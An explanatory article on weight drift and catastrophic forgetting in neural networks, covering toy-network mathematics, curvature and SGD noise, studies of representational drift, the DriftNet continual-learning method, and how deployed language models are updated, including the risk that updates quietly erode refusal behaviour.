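# Weight drift and forgetting: whether continued movement of a model's weights preserves or erodes what it has learned

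## What weight drift is and why it might help or harm

Weight drift is the cumulative movement of a neural network's weights away from their earlier values, whether or not the network's behaviour changes. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights. It takes in text and outputs a list of probabilities for the next fragment of text.

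A training program sets a network's weights automatically. It runs examples through the network and computes a score called the loss, which is higher when the outputs are worse. It then works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this, often many thousands of times. Each step usually uses only a small sample of the examples, so successive steps go in slightly different directions, and the weights can keep moving after the loss has stopped falling.

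Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training, the longest stage, uses an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as medical questions or computer code. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline harmful requests, and this refusal behaviour depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. Drift can be measured from just two checkpoints by subtracting each old weight from its new value, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The result is a straight-line distance, so a weight that changed and then returned to its old value adds nothing to it.

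### Forgetting and continual learning

New training can damage old skills by moving the weights they depend on. Forgetting is a fall in performance on something learned earlier, caused by later training. The target task is the one being trained, and a prior task is anything the model could already do. The word "catastrophic" dates to 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who were studying networks as models of human memory, described the abrupt and drastic loss of old material as catastrophic interference.

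Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data while trying to keep what it learned before. The main difficulty, called the stability–plasticity dilemma, is that a network has trouble learning if its weights are hard to change, but overwrites what it learned earlier if they change freely. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together avoids this problem but is very expensive for a large model.

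### Four changes that go by the name of drift

A toy network with two weights shows how the meanings of drift differ. The network multiplies its input by the weight *a*, then multiplies the result by the weight *b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, an input of 5 becomes 10 inside the network and 30 at the output. If training moves the weights to *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, the same input becomes 30 inside the network and stays 30 at the output. The weights have changed a lot and the internal activity has tripled, but the network still gives the same output for every possible input.

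The change in *a* and *b* is weight drift. The change in the number inside is representational drift if it lasts. Neuroscientists coined that term for shifts in brain cells' responses over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to artificial networks and adds two conditions. The change must accumulate rather than fluctuate around a fixed point, and performance on the task must stay the same. If performance also changes, the paper classes the change as learning or forgetting. The definition of weight drift doesn't require stable performance, so we can ask whether any given drift did harm.

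Behaviour can drift as well. If training had moved the toy network to *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, its output for 5 would have become 40. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely in products, uses "behavioral drift" for differences between successive releases of a general-purpose model, which can appear even while its overall capabilities improve. But behaviour can also change when no weight has moved. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company reduced how long its GPT-5.2 Thinking model reasons at some settings. It reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake, so users who chose that setting got less reasoning for some weeks, until the company restored it on 4 February.

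The incoming data can drift while the weights stay fixed. A model that learned who held which public office will keep giving the same names after an election, so its accuracy falls even though it has forgotten nothing. Data drift is a common reason to retrain a model, and retraining moves the weights.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

Two versions of a language model behave the same if they give the same probabilities for the same prompt. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far two models' output probabilities differ. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the old probability multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one.

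If an update lowers a model's probability of refusing a certain harmful request from 0.9 to 0.6, its probability of complying rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Refusing contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.365, to the KL divergence, and complying contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about −0.139. The KL divergence is their sum, about 0.226. It would be exactly 0 for two identical models and about 0.0005 if the probability of refusing fell only from 0.9 to 0.89. KL divergence also depends on the order of the models, so putting the new model's probabilities first gives about 0.311 for the original update.

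Researchers usually average this number over many prompts, so the result depends heavily on which prompts they choose. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request of this kind, and the update doesn't change any other answers, the average is roughly 0.0002. That is close to zero even though the model now refuses those requests a third less often.

### The claims in dispute

Research on drift and forgetting contains a strong claim about benefits, a weaker claim about benefits, and a claim about safety. People who argue about "drift" sometimes have different claims in mind.

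The strong claim is that drift itself protects old skills. One argument for it comes from theories of the brain, in which a network whose weights keep changing while its performance stays level samples many solutions to the same task and may settle on one that better withstands later disturbance. Another argument is that networks trained on many tasks in a row gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, possibly because their weights have moved so far from their random starting values, and that resetting some weights or pulling them back towards those values helps. This second argument is weaker than it looks because it concerns learning new things, and van der Veldt and colleagues point out that methods of this type do not prevent forgetting. It also suggests that drift away from the starting values may cause the problem, since the remedies reverse it.

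Van der Veldt and colleagues argue that drift is compatible with keeping old skills, but they reject the stronger claim that drift helps preserve them. Some methods against forgetting hold important weights in place. Others let the weights move freely and protect performance in other ways, such as mixing old examples into the new training. Drift occurs under this second group of methods, but they find "no obvious benefit of drift in terms of stability" and treat it as a by-product.

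A single network whose weights have moved without any forgetting is enough to establish the weak claim, and the toy network is a small example. The strong claim needs a comparison between networks that differ only in how much they drift, in which the one that drifts more forgets less. A method that moves the weights and preserves old skills is not enough to establish the strong claim, because another part of the method may be preserving those skills.

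Drift can still do harm even if both claims are true. A model cannot forget if its weights and everything around them stay fixed, so all forgetting, in the sense used here, comes from some movement of the weights. That movement can keep doing harm after performance on the target task stops improving. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with Evolution Strategies, a method based on random changes to the weights, and an old skill kept declining after the new one had levelled off.

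The safety claim is that drift in a deployed model can remove behaviour that nobody is measuring. This can be true even if drift is not generally harmful. A direction is flat for a given task if moving the weights along it changes the loss on that task little or not at all. A movement that leaves coding and arithmetic untouched may still sharply raise the loss on refusals. Training will not correct this unless the loss includes refusals, and the developers will not notice it unless they test refusals. The safety claim and the weak claim can therefore both be true of the same update.

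Weight drift is a bigger problem after release, because a model's evaluations apply only to the exact weights tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists these evaluations as a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. It argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is therefore "loss of certification", not computing time. The updated model may be just as safe, but the old documents no longer show that it is.

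### When the weights of a model in service change

The benefits and harms of drift matter for a deployed model only if its weights change, and most of the time they do not. Conversing with a model does not train it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as a model being "trained once and frozen", and Abdi and colleagues likewise describe most leading systems as static after training. Drift in a deployed model therefore comes from updates, when a developer replaces one set of weights with another.

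How visible that moment is depends on the provider and the model name a customer uses. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, says that the weights behind a given model ID never change and that any updated version gets a new ID. It adds that the surrounding systems, including safety classifiers and the logic that picks words from the model's probabilities, can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. OpenAI also offers a name, "chat-latest", that does not stay tied to one model. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company replaced the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. These entries do not state whether each new model continued from the weights of the last. Where it did not, the change in behaviour is real, but it makes little sense to call the difference between the two sets of weights drift.

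Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, departs most clearly from slow, occasional updates. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The system gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and deploys it if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. For Tab, its code-suggestion model, Cursor reports that releasing a checkpoint and gathering users' responses for the next round of training takes one and a half to two hours.

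Even here, each checkpoint stays fixed while it serves users, so the norm still holds in a weaker form. But the interval between checkpoints has shrunk, which leaves less time to test anything beyond a standard set of skills.

In a research experiment, Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers to mathematics problems, and blocked all ordinary training. The model wrote code that changed its weights directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen, but it withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys designs that would update weights during ordinary use, and warns that they bring back the old problems of forgetting and instability.

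### Memory notes and prompt changes

A chatbot that remembers a user's name has usually stored it in a note rather than changed its weights. ChatGPT's saved memories, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, are a list of details about the user. OpenAI says it may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, in which case the same weights process a longer text. Such notes can improve a model's performance. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that sells memory systems, gave frozen models an external store of written rules distilled from earlier attempts. Success rates rose over repeated trials, while those of the same models without the store stayed flat.

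A prompt change also works through text. Developers place a standing instruction, the system prompt, before every conversation and can rewrite it quickly. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt. On 10 February, it announced an update to the model that made its tone "more measured and grounded". Users would have noticed a change of manner both times, but only the second change might have involved new weights, and OpenAI did not say in its notes whether it did.

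Mistakes are harder to undo in weights than in prompts or notes. A developer can restore an old prompt word for word, or delete a bad note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for a note that ranks so low in search that the system no longer finds it, but the note still exists and someone can inspect it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that editing weights is different, because nothing is stored to show what the edit replaced or how to reverse it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint recovers the old behaviour but discards everything the model has learned since, and it helps only if somebody has noticed the loss.

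Notes can also outlast the model that first used them. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says users' earlier conversations and stated preferences can carry over when a newer model replaces an older one. An assistant may therefore recall the same personal details from one week to the next while a different set of weights determines which requests it refuses.

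## How weights can move without changing behaviour: training noise in a two-layer network

Suppose task A requires the toy network, which outputs *a*·*b*·*x*, to return its input *x* unchanged. Any weights with *a*·*b* = 1 do this perfectly. If the weights move from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), the output is still *x*, but the hidden value *a*·*x* has doubled. Suppose the network also had learned task B, which multiplies that hidden value by a fixed weight of 1 and should return *x* as well. After the move it returns 2*x* instead, so the network fails task B even though it still does task A perfectly.

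The weights that solve task A form a curve, and only the point (1, 1) on that curve also solves task B. Large networks usually have many more weights than a task requires, so the set of solutions is much larger and the weights can move more without changing the network's behaviour on the task.

### What a given movement costs

The loss on a task rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Hessian, *H*, describes this curvature in a square table, where each entry gives the rate at which the slope of the loss along one weight changes as another weight (or the same one) moves. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for a small weight change δ the loss rises by about ½ δᵀ*H*δ. Multiplying each entry of *H* by the changes in its two weights and adding up the results gives δᵀ*H*δ.

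If the loss is half the mean squared error and the squared inputs average 1, the loss on task A is ½(*ab* − 1)² and the loss on task B is ½(*a* − 1)². At (1, 1) every entry of task A's Hessian is 1, so the formula reduces to half the square of the sum of the two weight changes.

| Change in (*a*, *b*) from (1, 1) | True loss on A | Formula's estimate for A | True loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.005 |
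| (+0.1, +0.1) | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| (+1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Raising both weights by 0.1 damages task A about 440 times as much as raising one and lowering the other, although both moves cover the same distance and do equal damage to task B. For the large move to (2, 0.5), the formula predicts some damage to task A when there is none, because it treats the curve of solutions as a straight line.

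If δ is random and spreads evenly over *d* weights, the squared change in each weight averages ‖δ‖²/*d*, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the movement. The cross terms between different weights cancel on average, so only the diagonal of *H* contributes. The expected rise in loss is ½(‖δ‖²/*d*)·tr(*H*), where the trace tr(*H*) is the sum of the diagonal entries. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives the same average for Gaussian noise added to the weights. In the two-weight network the trace is *a*² + *b*², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Both points solve task A perfectly, but a small random movement raises the loss on average more than twice as much from (2, 0.5) as from (1, 1).

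The worst case depends instead on the largest eigenvalue of *H*, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) draws this distinction between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. If a model has 1,000 weights, with a curvature of 1 in ten directions and 0 in all the others, a movement along one of those ten directions raises the loss 100 times as much as a random movement of the same length does on average. We therefore can't tell much about forgetting from how far a model's weights have moved unless we also know the direction.

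*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) applied this mathematics to forgetting, taking *H* from the first task and δ from training on the second. It suggests treating δ as random relative to the first task's steep directions, which is a strong assumption because two tasks that use the same weights may well move them along the same steep directions.

The formula also assumes that the weights start at a minimum of the old task's loss. Otherwise the loss has a slope as well as a curvature, and an update along the slope can raise or lower the loss directly. The movement must also be small. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) gives an error term that grows with the cube of the distance, and *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) also requires that the curvature not change too abruptly nearby.

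*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) tested this on real networks by storing a summary of each old task and using it to estimate later forgetting over sequences of five tasks. The estimates scored between 0.40 and 0.79 when forgetting was slow and between 0.01 and 0.78 when it was fast, where 0 means no relation to the measured forgetting and 1 means a perfect one. The lowest score came from one of the oldest summaries. A formula for small movements gets less reliable as the movements add up. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) offers some support from language models. It measured curvature after fine-tuning on several safety data sets and found lower curvature for SaferDialogues, the one that appeared to lead to less forgetting.

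### Why training noise moves the weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, is noisy because each step uses a small sample of examples. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied how this noise affects the two-weight network. They tracked *a*² − *b*², which is 0 at (1, 1) and 3.75 at (2, 0.5).

With no noise and very small steps, this difference never changes, so the starting weights determine where on the curve the network ends up. With SGD the difference shrinks to zero, so a network at (2, 0.5) drifts back towards (1, 1). Adding independent Gaussian noise to the weights instead makes the difference grow without limit. Noise can therefore move weights towards one particular solution or make them wander, depending on its source.

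SGD noise can also vanish if every training answer is exactly right, because no example produces a gradient once *a*·*b* = 1, and the weights stop. Ziyin and colleagues used answers with random errors, so individual examples kept moving the weights after the average loss had reached its minimum. The same trade-off between two sets of weights exists in much larger networks, including the attention layers of language models, where one matrix can grow while another shrinks to compensate.

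### A random walk among equally good solutions

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) analysed this kind of drift for a larger network in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*. They wanted to explain representational drift in the piriform cortex, a brain area that processes smells, where responses to more familiar odours drift more slowly.

Their network has *n* inputs, a hidden layer of at least *n* units, and *n* outputs, and it learns to reproduce its input. Like the two-weight network, it is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. It trains on one random example at a time from a fixed distribution. The loss also includes weight decay, a penalty of strength γ on large weights.

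Weight decay favours balanced layers, so the network is no longer free to make one layer larger and the other smaller. In a two-weight network, this would leave no curve to drift along. A wider network can still rotate its hidden activity. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, with each unit carrying one input. If the input weights rotate the activity by 90 degrees and the output weights rotate it back, the two units swap inputs (one with its sign reversed) and the output stays exactly the same. If a task B read one of those hidden units through a fixed weight, it would now receive the wrong input.

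All the rotated solutions have the same minimum loss. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov split the network's movement near this set into two parts:

- **Off the set.** Each example pushes the weights slightly off the set, and the gradient pulls them back. The deviations stay bounded, with a variance proportional to the learning rate η. With standard Gaussian inputs, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, the length of the hidden activity varies by only about 0.2%.
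- **Along the set.** Nothing pulls the weights back to where they were before, so movements along the set accumulate as a random walk, or diffusion.

The diffusion depends on the deviations. When the weights lie exactly on the set, an example's gradient has no component along it. Only when an earlier example has pushed them off does the next one also push them sideways. The diffusion rate is therefore proportional to η³: squaring the step contributes two factors of η, and the size of the deviations contributes the third. For standard Gaussian inputs, the rate per training step for one input's hidden activity is

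*D* = η³γ⁴(*n* − 1)(*n* + 2) / [16(1 − γ)].

This drift can be extremely slow. With ten inputs and the values of η and γ above, the formula implies that the hidden activity would take roughly 200 billion steps to turn by a typical angle of one radian, or 57 degrees. Multiplying the learning rate by 20 would make the drift 8,000 times faster. Without weight decay the drift rate is zero, because in this network the same weights would then be best for every example.

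To model familiarity, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov showed the network one input with probability α and random inputs the rest of the time. The network's representation of the frequent input always drifted more slowly than its representations of the others. For a large network with α = 0.5, their formula predicts a little under half the drift rate of the other inputs. They tested the theory by training more than 10,000 copies of a network from the same starting weights on different random examples, and the simulated rates closely matched the predictions.

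This experiment did not test whether the network retains an old task, because every kind of input kept appearing and training kept correcting any error. If one kind of input became rare, the equations predict that the network would reproduce it less fully. The trained network returns a fraction 1 − γ/*s* of an input, where *s* is the average squared size of the inputs in that direction. At γ = 0.04 this is 96% when *s* = 1, but only 50% when *s* falls to 0.08. The theory assumes that *s* always stays above γ, because the fraction reaches zero when *s* = γ. So the model shows that drift is harmless to a task still in training, but it does not establish what happens once training on that task stops.

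### Drift from inputs the network ignores

Data that a task does not need can add to the drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied four small networks, two of which used learning rules closer to those proposed for the brain. The simplest network keeps the *m* directions in which its inputs vary most and ignores the other *n* − *m*.

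Once the network has learned, an example produces no update if it lies entirely in the directions the network ignores or entirely in those it keeps. But most examples contain some of both, and the product of the two parts changes the weights. When the ignored part is small, the drift rate is proportional to η³ times the number of ignored directions times the square of their variance. Doubling that variance quadruples the drift rate, even though the ignored part doesn't affect what the trained network should output.

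Pashakhanloo found the same pattern with images of handwritten digits, which he reduced to 20 numbers each. As the network kept more of the 20 directions, drift first sped up because there were more ways to rotate. It then fell to zero when the network kept all 20, because no irrelevant directions remained. Larger irrelevant inputs also sped up drift in a simulated nonlinear network, although the formulas cover only linear networks and small learning rates.

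The drift also depends on the type of noise. Independent noise added to every weight moves the network directly along the set of solutions, without first pushing it off that set. The resulting drift is equally fast in all directions, and above a certain noise level it exceeds the drift from learning.

In all these networks, the layer that reads the hidden activity (the readout) can adjust as that activity changes. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) found that error on new examples stayed low while the whole network kept training with a little noise. When they froze the output weights and let the hidden weights drift with no learning signal, performance fell significantly. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* similarly found in simulations that random drift quickly degraded a fixed readout,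 although small changes to the readout's weights could compensate for drift in real neural recordings. An old skill whose examples have left the training data is like the frozen readout, since nothing adjusts it to the new hidden activity.

### Does drift find more robust solutions?

Drift could protect a skill by moving the network to weights where later changes do less harm to that skill. In the two-weight network, SGD does this for task A. Moving from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) reduces the trace from 4.25 to 2, so later random movements do less than half as much damage. But the same move halves the hidden value, which would ruin performance on a prior task that relied on its old size, so a flatter solution for the task in training isn't necessarily safer for a prior one.

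Not every kind of drift leads to a flatter place. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, the curvatures depend only on the inputs and the weight decay, so they are the same at every point on the set. The random walk keeps changing the hidden activity indefinitely without making the network more robust.

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, found a directed drift in other networks. They illustrate it with the loss (*xy*)², where *x* and *y* are now the weights. This loss is zero all along the line *y* = 0, but the valley around the line widens as *x* approaches zero. If noise pushes the weights from (3, 0) to (3, 0.1), the slope is 1.8 in the *y* direction and 0.06 in the *x* direction. The next step therefore moves the weights mostly back towards the line but also slightly towards the wider part of the valley, and these slight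 movements add up over many steps.

In their main simulation, an agent moves along a corridor and a network with one hidden layer predicts what it will see next. The network learned the task quickly. As noisy training continued, the number of active hidden units slowly fell and the remaining units became more informative about the agent's position, while the loss stayed about the same. Undirected drift followed. The authors varied the task, the learning rule and the noise, and report that nearly all of 1,151 simulations first reached a low loss and then drifted slowly in a particular direction. Plain gradient descent without noise produced no further change after the network had learned the task.

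Ratzon and colleagues suggest that flatter solutions should withstand disturbances better, but they trained each network on only one task, so their results are not evidence that drift prevents forgetting.

Other work supports the idea that SGD tends to move towards flatter solutions. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes SGD near the minimum-loss set as a random walk plus a systematic movement in that direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, saw networks repeatedly escape from steep valleys into flatter ones before settling. More noise prolonged this exploratory phase.

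However, SGD can also pull the weights towards steeper solutions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a linear network of any depth exactly, for small learning rates. They found that SGD prefers solutions where the gradient varies least from sample to sample. These are the flattest solutions only if the errors in the training answers are equally large and independent across outputs. If one output has much larger errors than another, SGD moves towards steeper solutions, even when flatter ones fit the data just as well. In a deep network with two outputs, making the errors on one output ten times larger than on the other makes the final solution roughly ten times steeper than the flattest one available.

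Xu and colleagues also found that uneven noise produced steeper solutions in several nonlinear networks, including transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They suggest that training on language may produce uneven noise, because a word like "the" is often easier to predict than a noun or verb. If so, it would be risky to assume that continued training makes a language model's old skills more robust.

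In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) ran the most direct test of whether drift protects old memories. They simulated a layer of 12 neurons with 15 inputs. Each neuron outputs nothing below one threshold and a constant maximum above a higher one, so a small change in its input affects its output only when the input is between the two. They call neurons in this range "engaged".

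They argue that most solutions have few engaged neurons if the weights can grow fairly large. This is because a neuron between the thresholds needs exactly the right input to produce a given output, while a silent or saturated neuron gives the same output over a wide range of inputs. A random walk through the solutions will therefore usually end up at one with few engaged neurons. These solutions also withstand changes to the weights better, so in this model drift makes the network more robust without any pull towards flatness.

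This makes new learning harder, because gradient descent gets no signal from neurons that do not respond to small changes. Natrajan and Fitzgerald added a step called allocation, which moves neurons back into the responsive range for each new input before the network learns it.

They then taught networks one memory after another, training only on the newest. Some networks drifted between memories and others did not. New learning disturbed the inputs to the neurons equally in both groups, but the drifting networks made smaller errors on their old memories. This is close to the comparison needed to test the strong claim, and the result supports that claim. DriftNet, a continual-learning method, keeps weights moving on purpose in the same hope that movement can find better-protected solutions.

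But unlike ordinary training noise, the drift in this experiment was restricted to movements that left the output for every stored memory unchanged. Applying this restriction required the inputs for all of those memories. Unrestricted drift could have damaged the old memories before the next one arrived. The mathematics behind the simulation also works only when the network stores no more memories than it has inputs, which here means at most 15.

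## Methods that use weight movement on purpose: DriftNet, plateau profiling and weight averaging

*Drift to Remember* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested drift without the restriction Natrajan and Fitzgerald had placed on it. Its method, DriftNet, lets noise move the weights freely while a network learns one task after another. DriftNet saves copies of the weights along the way and chooses which to use for each question.

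Du and colleagues call drift "a critical mechanism to enhance lifelong learning". They argue that a network that settles at a single solution overwrites it when the next task arrives, while a network that keeps moving finds many solutions and loses them less easily. They are making the strong claim that drift itself protects old skills, and DriftNet's scores appear to support it strikingly well.

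### How DriftNet works

DriftNet combines a continuously trained network with a store of checkpoints. It gets no information about when one task ends and another begins, or about which task a test question belongs to.

The network trains on the current data with noise. Besides the usual noise from training on small batches of examples, Du and colleagues tried three ways of adding more: switching off random units (dropout), adding random numbers to the inputs, and adding random numbers to the gradient.

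At regular intervals, DriftNet saves a checkpoint and sorts all its saved checkpoints into groups. To do this, it runs each checkpoint on a small buffer of past examples and records the loss on each one. Every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. Checkpoints from the same task do well on that task's examples and differently on the rest, so their lists of losses are similar. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, groups checkpoints with similar lists and doesn't require the number of tasks as an input.

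DriftNet runs each question through every stored checkpoint. It measures how much the outputs vary within each group of checkpoints, chooses the group whose outputs vary least, and returns the average of that group's outputs. For images, each output is a list of class probabilities, and DriftNet measures the variation by adding up the variances of each class's probability within the group.

This procedure relies on checkpoints from the right task producing similar outputs and checkpoints from the wrong task producing different ones. The noise matters because without it, the checkpoints in a group could be almost identical, and their outputs would then agree on every input, including inputs from tasks they had never been trained on.

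### Why disagreement reveals the task

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a model that multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant term that should be zero in both tasks. In task 1, the second input is always 0, and the right answer is the sum of the inputs. The first and third weights must therefore be 1, but the second can take any value because it always multiplies zero. In task 2, the second input always equals the first, and the right answer is minus the sum of the inputs. The third weight must therefore be −1, and the first two can be any pair that adds up to −2.

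Suppose DriftNet has saved two checkpoints from each task, and noise has given them different values for the weights that are free to vary:

| Checkpoint's three weights | Output for a task 1 input (1, 0, 1) | Output for a task 2 input (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Task 1: (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Task 2: (−1, −1, −1) | −2 | −3 |
| Task 2: (−3, 1, −1) | −4 | −3 |
| Correct answer | 2 | −3 |

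For each input, only the checkpoints from the right task agree, so DriftNet chooses the correct group both times. If the two checkpoints in each group had been identical, they would have agreed on every input, and DriftNet would have had no basis for choosing between the groups.

Ordinary batch noise can't provide this variety here. In task 1 the second weight gets no gradient, and in task 2 the first and second weights always get the same gradient, so the difference between them never changes. Du and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the gradient. With very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.001), DriftNet chose the right group 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing between two groups. Its accuracy was 94.4% at a noise level of 0.3 and stayed high up to 6, but fell to 49.1% at 10. Sorting checkpoints into groups also remained accurate only up to a noise level of about 6.

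At a noise level of 3, DriftNet's average loss over both tasks was 0.0101. This was close to the lowest achievable loss, because the training answers contained random errors with a variance of 0.01. A comparison model that was trained without added noise and averaged the outputs of all its checkpoints had a loss of 4.22.

This experiment shows that DriftNet needs drift to choose well, but it also shows that drift cannot have preserved task 1 inside the moving network. Task 1 needs a third weight of 1 and task 2 needs one of −1, so the network has to lose task 1 to learn task 2. DriftNet can still answer questions from task 1 only because it kept the old checkpoints.

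### Results on images and text

The image tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Du and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten. After the last task, each method had to classify images from all the tasks without a label showing which task each image came from. For text, they trained a version of the early language model GPT-2 to sort news articles by topic, predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, sort encyclopedia entries by category and sort Yahoo questions by topic, in that order.

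| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Four text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all tasks at once | 84.3% | 49.3% | 80.4% |
| DriftNet | 80.2% | 41.8% | 70.4% |
| Generative classifier | 58.7% | 25.2% | not reported |
| "Stable" | 19.2% | 12.8% | 18.3% |

Joint training shows roughly what a network could achieve without having to learn tasks in sequence. DriftNet came within about four percentage points of it on CIFAR-10, but trailed it by seven or eight on CIFAR-100 and by ten on text. The generative classifier trains a separate classifier for each task, along with a model of that task's inputs, and picks the classifier whose model best fits the new input. In the image comparison, it did better than replay and the other continual-learning methods except DriftNet. DriftNet beat it by 17 to 22 points, even though only the generative classifier of the two was given the task boundaries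 during training.

The comparison with Stable is less informative than the large gap suggests. Stable trains one network on the tasks in sequence and averages the outputs of its ten latest checkpoints, which by the end of training mainly reflect the newest task. A method that classified the newest of five tasks perfectly and got everything else wrong would average 20%, very close to Stable's score on CIFAR-10.

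Despite its name, Stable's weights still move during training. In the image tests, it used the same small network and batch size of 16 as DriftNet. When DriftNet used only ordinary batch noise, the two networks were therefore trained the same way, as far as Du and colleagues describe it, and their weights should have drifted equally. Yet that version of DriftNet scored at least 80.2% on CIFAR-10, about 61 points more than Stable. This gap must come mainly from which checkpoints each method keeps and how it uses them.

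### What preserves the old tasks

DriftNet preserves its old skills in frozen checkpoints. Its moving network has no protection against forgetting, because it never trains on old examples again and no penalty keeps its weights near their earlier values. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that freezing the part of a network that learned a task can guarantee stable behaviour on that task, but also stops the network's internal activity for it from changing. They therefore class freezing as incompatible with representational drift. By that standard, the part of DriftNet that preserves old skills does not drift.

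Drift is still useful because it turns a single training run into a varied set of checkpoints, whose disagreements help DriftNet find the right group. But independently trained networks could provide variety too. A good control would train several networks on each task from different random starting weights, freeze them, and sort and choose between them as DriftNet does. If they did as well as DriftNet, retention would not depend on drift, though drift would still provide variety with less computation. Du and colleagues do not report this test.

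The text experiment separates the model's original knowledge from drift even more clearly, because Du and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves all the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. DriftNet's checkpoints were therefore different add-ons to the same unchanged model. The movement came from the learning rate schedule as well as from noise. The learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.01 and fell back four times per epoch (a full pass through the training data), and DriftNet saved a checkpoint each time the rate reached its minimum. Over five epochs, this gave 20 checkpoints per task.

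Keeping so many checkpoints takes a lot of storage and computation. In the image tests, DriftNet saved one every five epochs, so training for 100 epochs on each of five tasks would produce 100 checkpoints. The networks were small, with 20 filters in the first layer compared with 64 in the network used for joint training. If the later layers are smaller in the same proportion, each checkpoint has about a tenth as many weights as the joint network, and 100 checkpoints would have about ten times as many. DriftNet can limit how many checkpoints it keeps per group, but it must still run every input through all the ones it keeps.

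DriftNet also needs old data, because it uses a buffer of 500 past examples to sort its checkpoints. The abstract of *Drift to Remember* describes updating language models "using only new data", which is true only of the network's training. Someone who knew the task boundaries could label the checkpoints without the buffer, but knowing them would make the problem easier.

The test conditions may also have helped. Du and colleagues presented test images in batches of 16 and plotted how accuracy changed with batch size, which suggests that DriftNet uses a whole batch to choose a group. If all 16 images come from the same task, this is much easier than choosing from a single image. A chatbot, which may get a coding question from one user and a medical question from the next, would not have this advantage.

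Agreement between checkpoints would also be a poor guide to safety. If training on a new task removed a model's refusals, the newer checkpoints might all comply with a harmful request in similar ways, while the older ones might refuse it in varied ways. DriftNet would then choose the newer, less safe checkpoints.

### How much drift DriftNet needs

Du and colleagues tested the role of noise more directly by changing the batch size on CIFAR-10. Larger batches average over more examples, so successive steps vary less. With no other noise, DriftNet scored about 84% for batches of 16 to 100 images, but only 51.9% for batches of 3,000. The drift rate, which measures how much the network's internal activity for the same image varies over time, fell from about 1,765 to 1.7 as the batch size grew from 16 to 3,000.

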